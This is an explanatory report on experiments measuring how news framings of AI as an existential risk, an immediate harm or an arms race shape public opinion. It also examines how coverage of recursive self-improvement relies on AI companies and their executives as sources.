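Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether reading news that frames AI as an extinction risk changes how people answer questions about it. They ran three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and the United Kingdom between February and June 2024. They showed each participant five headlines with opening paragraphs on one theme (existential risk, immediate harms or benefits), except for a control group, which saw none. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that the themes would differ in content but not in style.

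Headlines about existential risk raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause an existential catastrophe by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. On a ten-point scale, the effect was weaker and could have been due to chance. People in every group remained more concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs than about extinction, and the extinction headlines did not consistently reduce their concern about immediate harms. At least for the public, this is evidence against Kayser-Bril's theory that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present problems. He worries mainly about politicians, whom the experiments did not cover.

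A change in how dangerous people think AI is doesn't necessarily change what they want done about it. Hoes and Gilardi asked about support for AI policies in one experiment, but their article focuses on perceived risks and doesn't report the result. Full articles may have more influence than headlines. In 2024, Americans who read a mock news story about AI's risks became clearly less supportive of developing AI and slightly more supportive of federal regulation, but the story was about jobs, health care, policing and schools rather than AI systems improving themselves.

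Frightening people also doesn't necessarily get them to act. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (2025) tested messages on 1,063 people and found that existential risk was the weakest theme for mobilising them. This fits the polls in which many voters thought extinction was likely but few put AI among their top issues.

A long discussion can have a larger effect on a willing audience. In *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, Kestin and Soares (2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a Harvard event about the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which Soares co-wrote. Among those who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate of the danger and nobody lowered it. None of the self-described experts raised theirs, and 20% lowered it. The median estimate afterwards was 70%. The respondents had chosen to attend and there was no comparison group, so the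 result is weak evidence about newspaper readers. It suggests, though, that newcomers, who include most of the public, are the easiest to persuade.

The evidence on framing AI as a race is older. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, from 2019, describes an experiment in which Americans read different messages about competition with China over military AI. Most of the messages had little effect, except for a warning about the risks of an arms race, which reduced agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI by 27%. Opinions about China and AI may have changed since then, and none of these experiments included questions about limits on self-improving AI.

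### Where the stories come from

If recursive self-improvement happens, it will start inside a handful of companies, so journalists depend on those companies to find out about it. *Behind the Curtain* (Axios, 7 May 2026) reported that Anthropic saw "early signs" of AI building itself. The source was Anthropic's own research agenda, which the company had shown to Axios before publishing it. Early access gets readers the news sooner, but outside experts can't criticise the document until they have seen it.

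The same article quoted Anthropic's Jack Clark, who put the chance of an AI model fully training its successor by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. A month later Hindustan Times gave his figure as the chance that an AI system would be able to create its successor with no human involvement. These are different claims, because a company might have that ability for years without using it. Both articles report one executive's judgement, but a reader who saw both could easily mistake it for two independent opinions, as could a reader who saw Kaplan's views in both the Guardian and Futurism.

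News coverage of AI depended on industry sources before the present boom. The Reuters Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry, and industry sources*, from 2018, found that a third of British articles on AI were based on industry sources, mostly chief executives and other senior managers. That was nearly twice as many as relied on academics and six times as many as relied on government. Elon Musk came up in 12% of the articles. The figures are too old to describe coverage of recursive self-improvement, but journalists' reason for relying on industry sources has if anything become stronger, since companies now publish less of their research.

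Quoting more academics would help only if journalists chose them well. In a separate study of which AI scholars appear in the news, the Reuters Institute found no significant relation between how often other researchers cited a scholar and how often journalists mentioned them. Only 6% of the scholars in the sample were women. The institute also warned that a growing number of academics have ties to AI companies, with unclear effects on what they say in public.

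Independent experts can't see inside the companies either. Zittrain explained to the Harvard Gazette what would have to be true for self-improvement to work, but when the interviewer asked whether it was getting close, he answered partly by saying that many leaders of the frontier companies believed it was.
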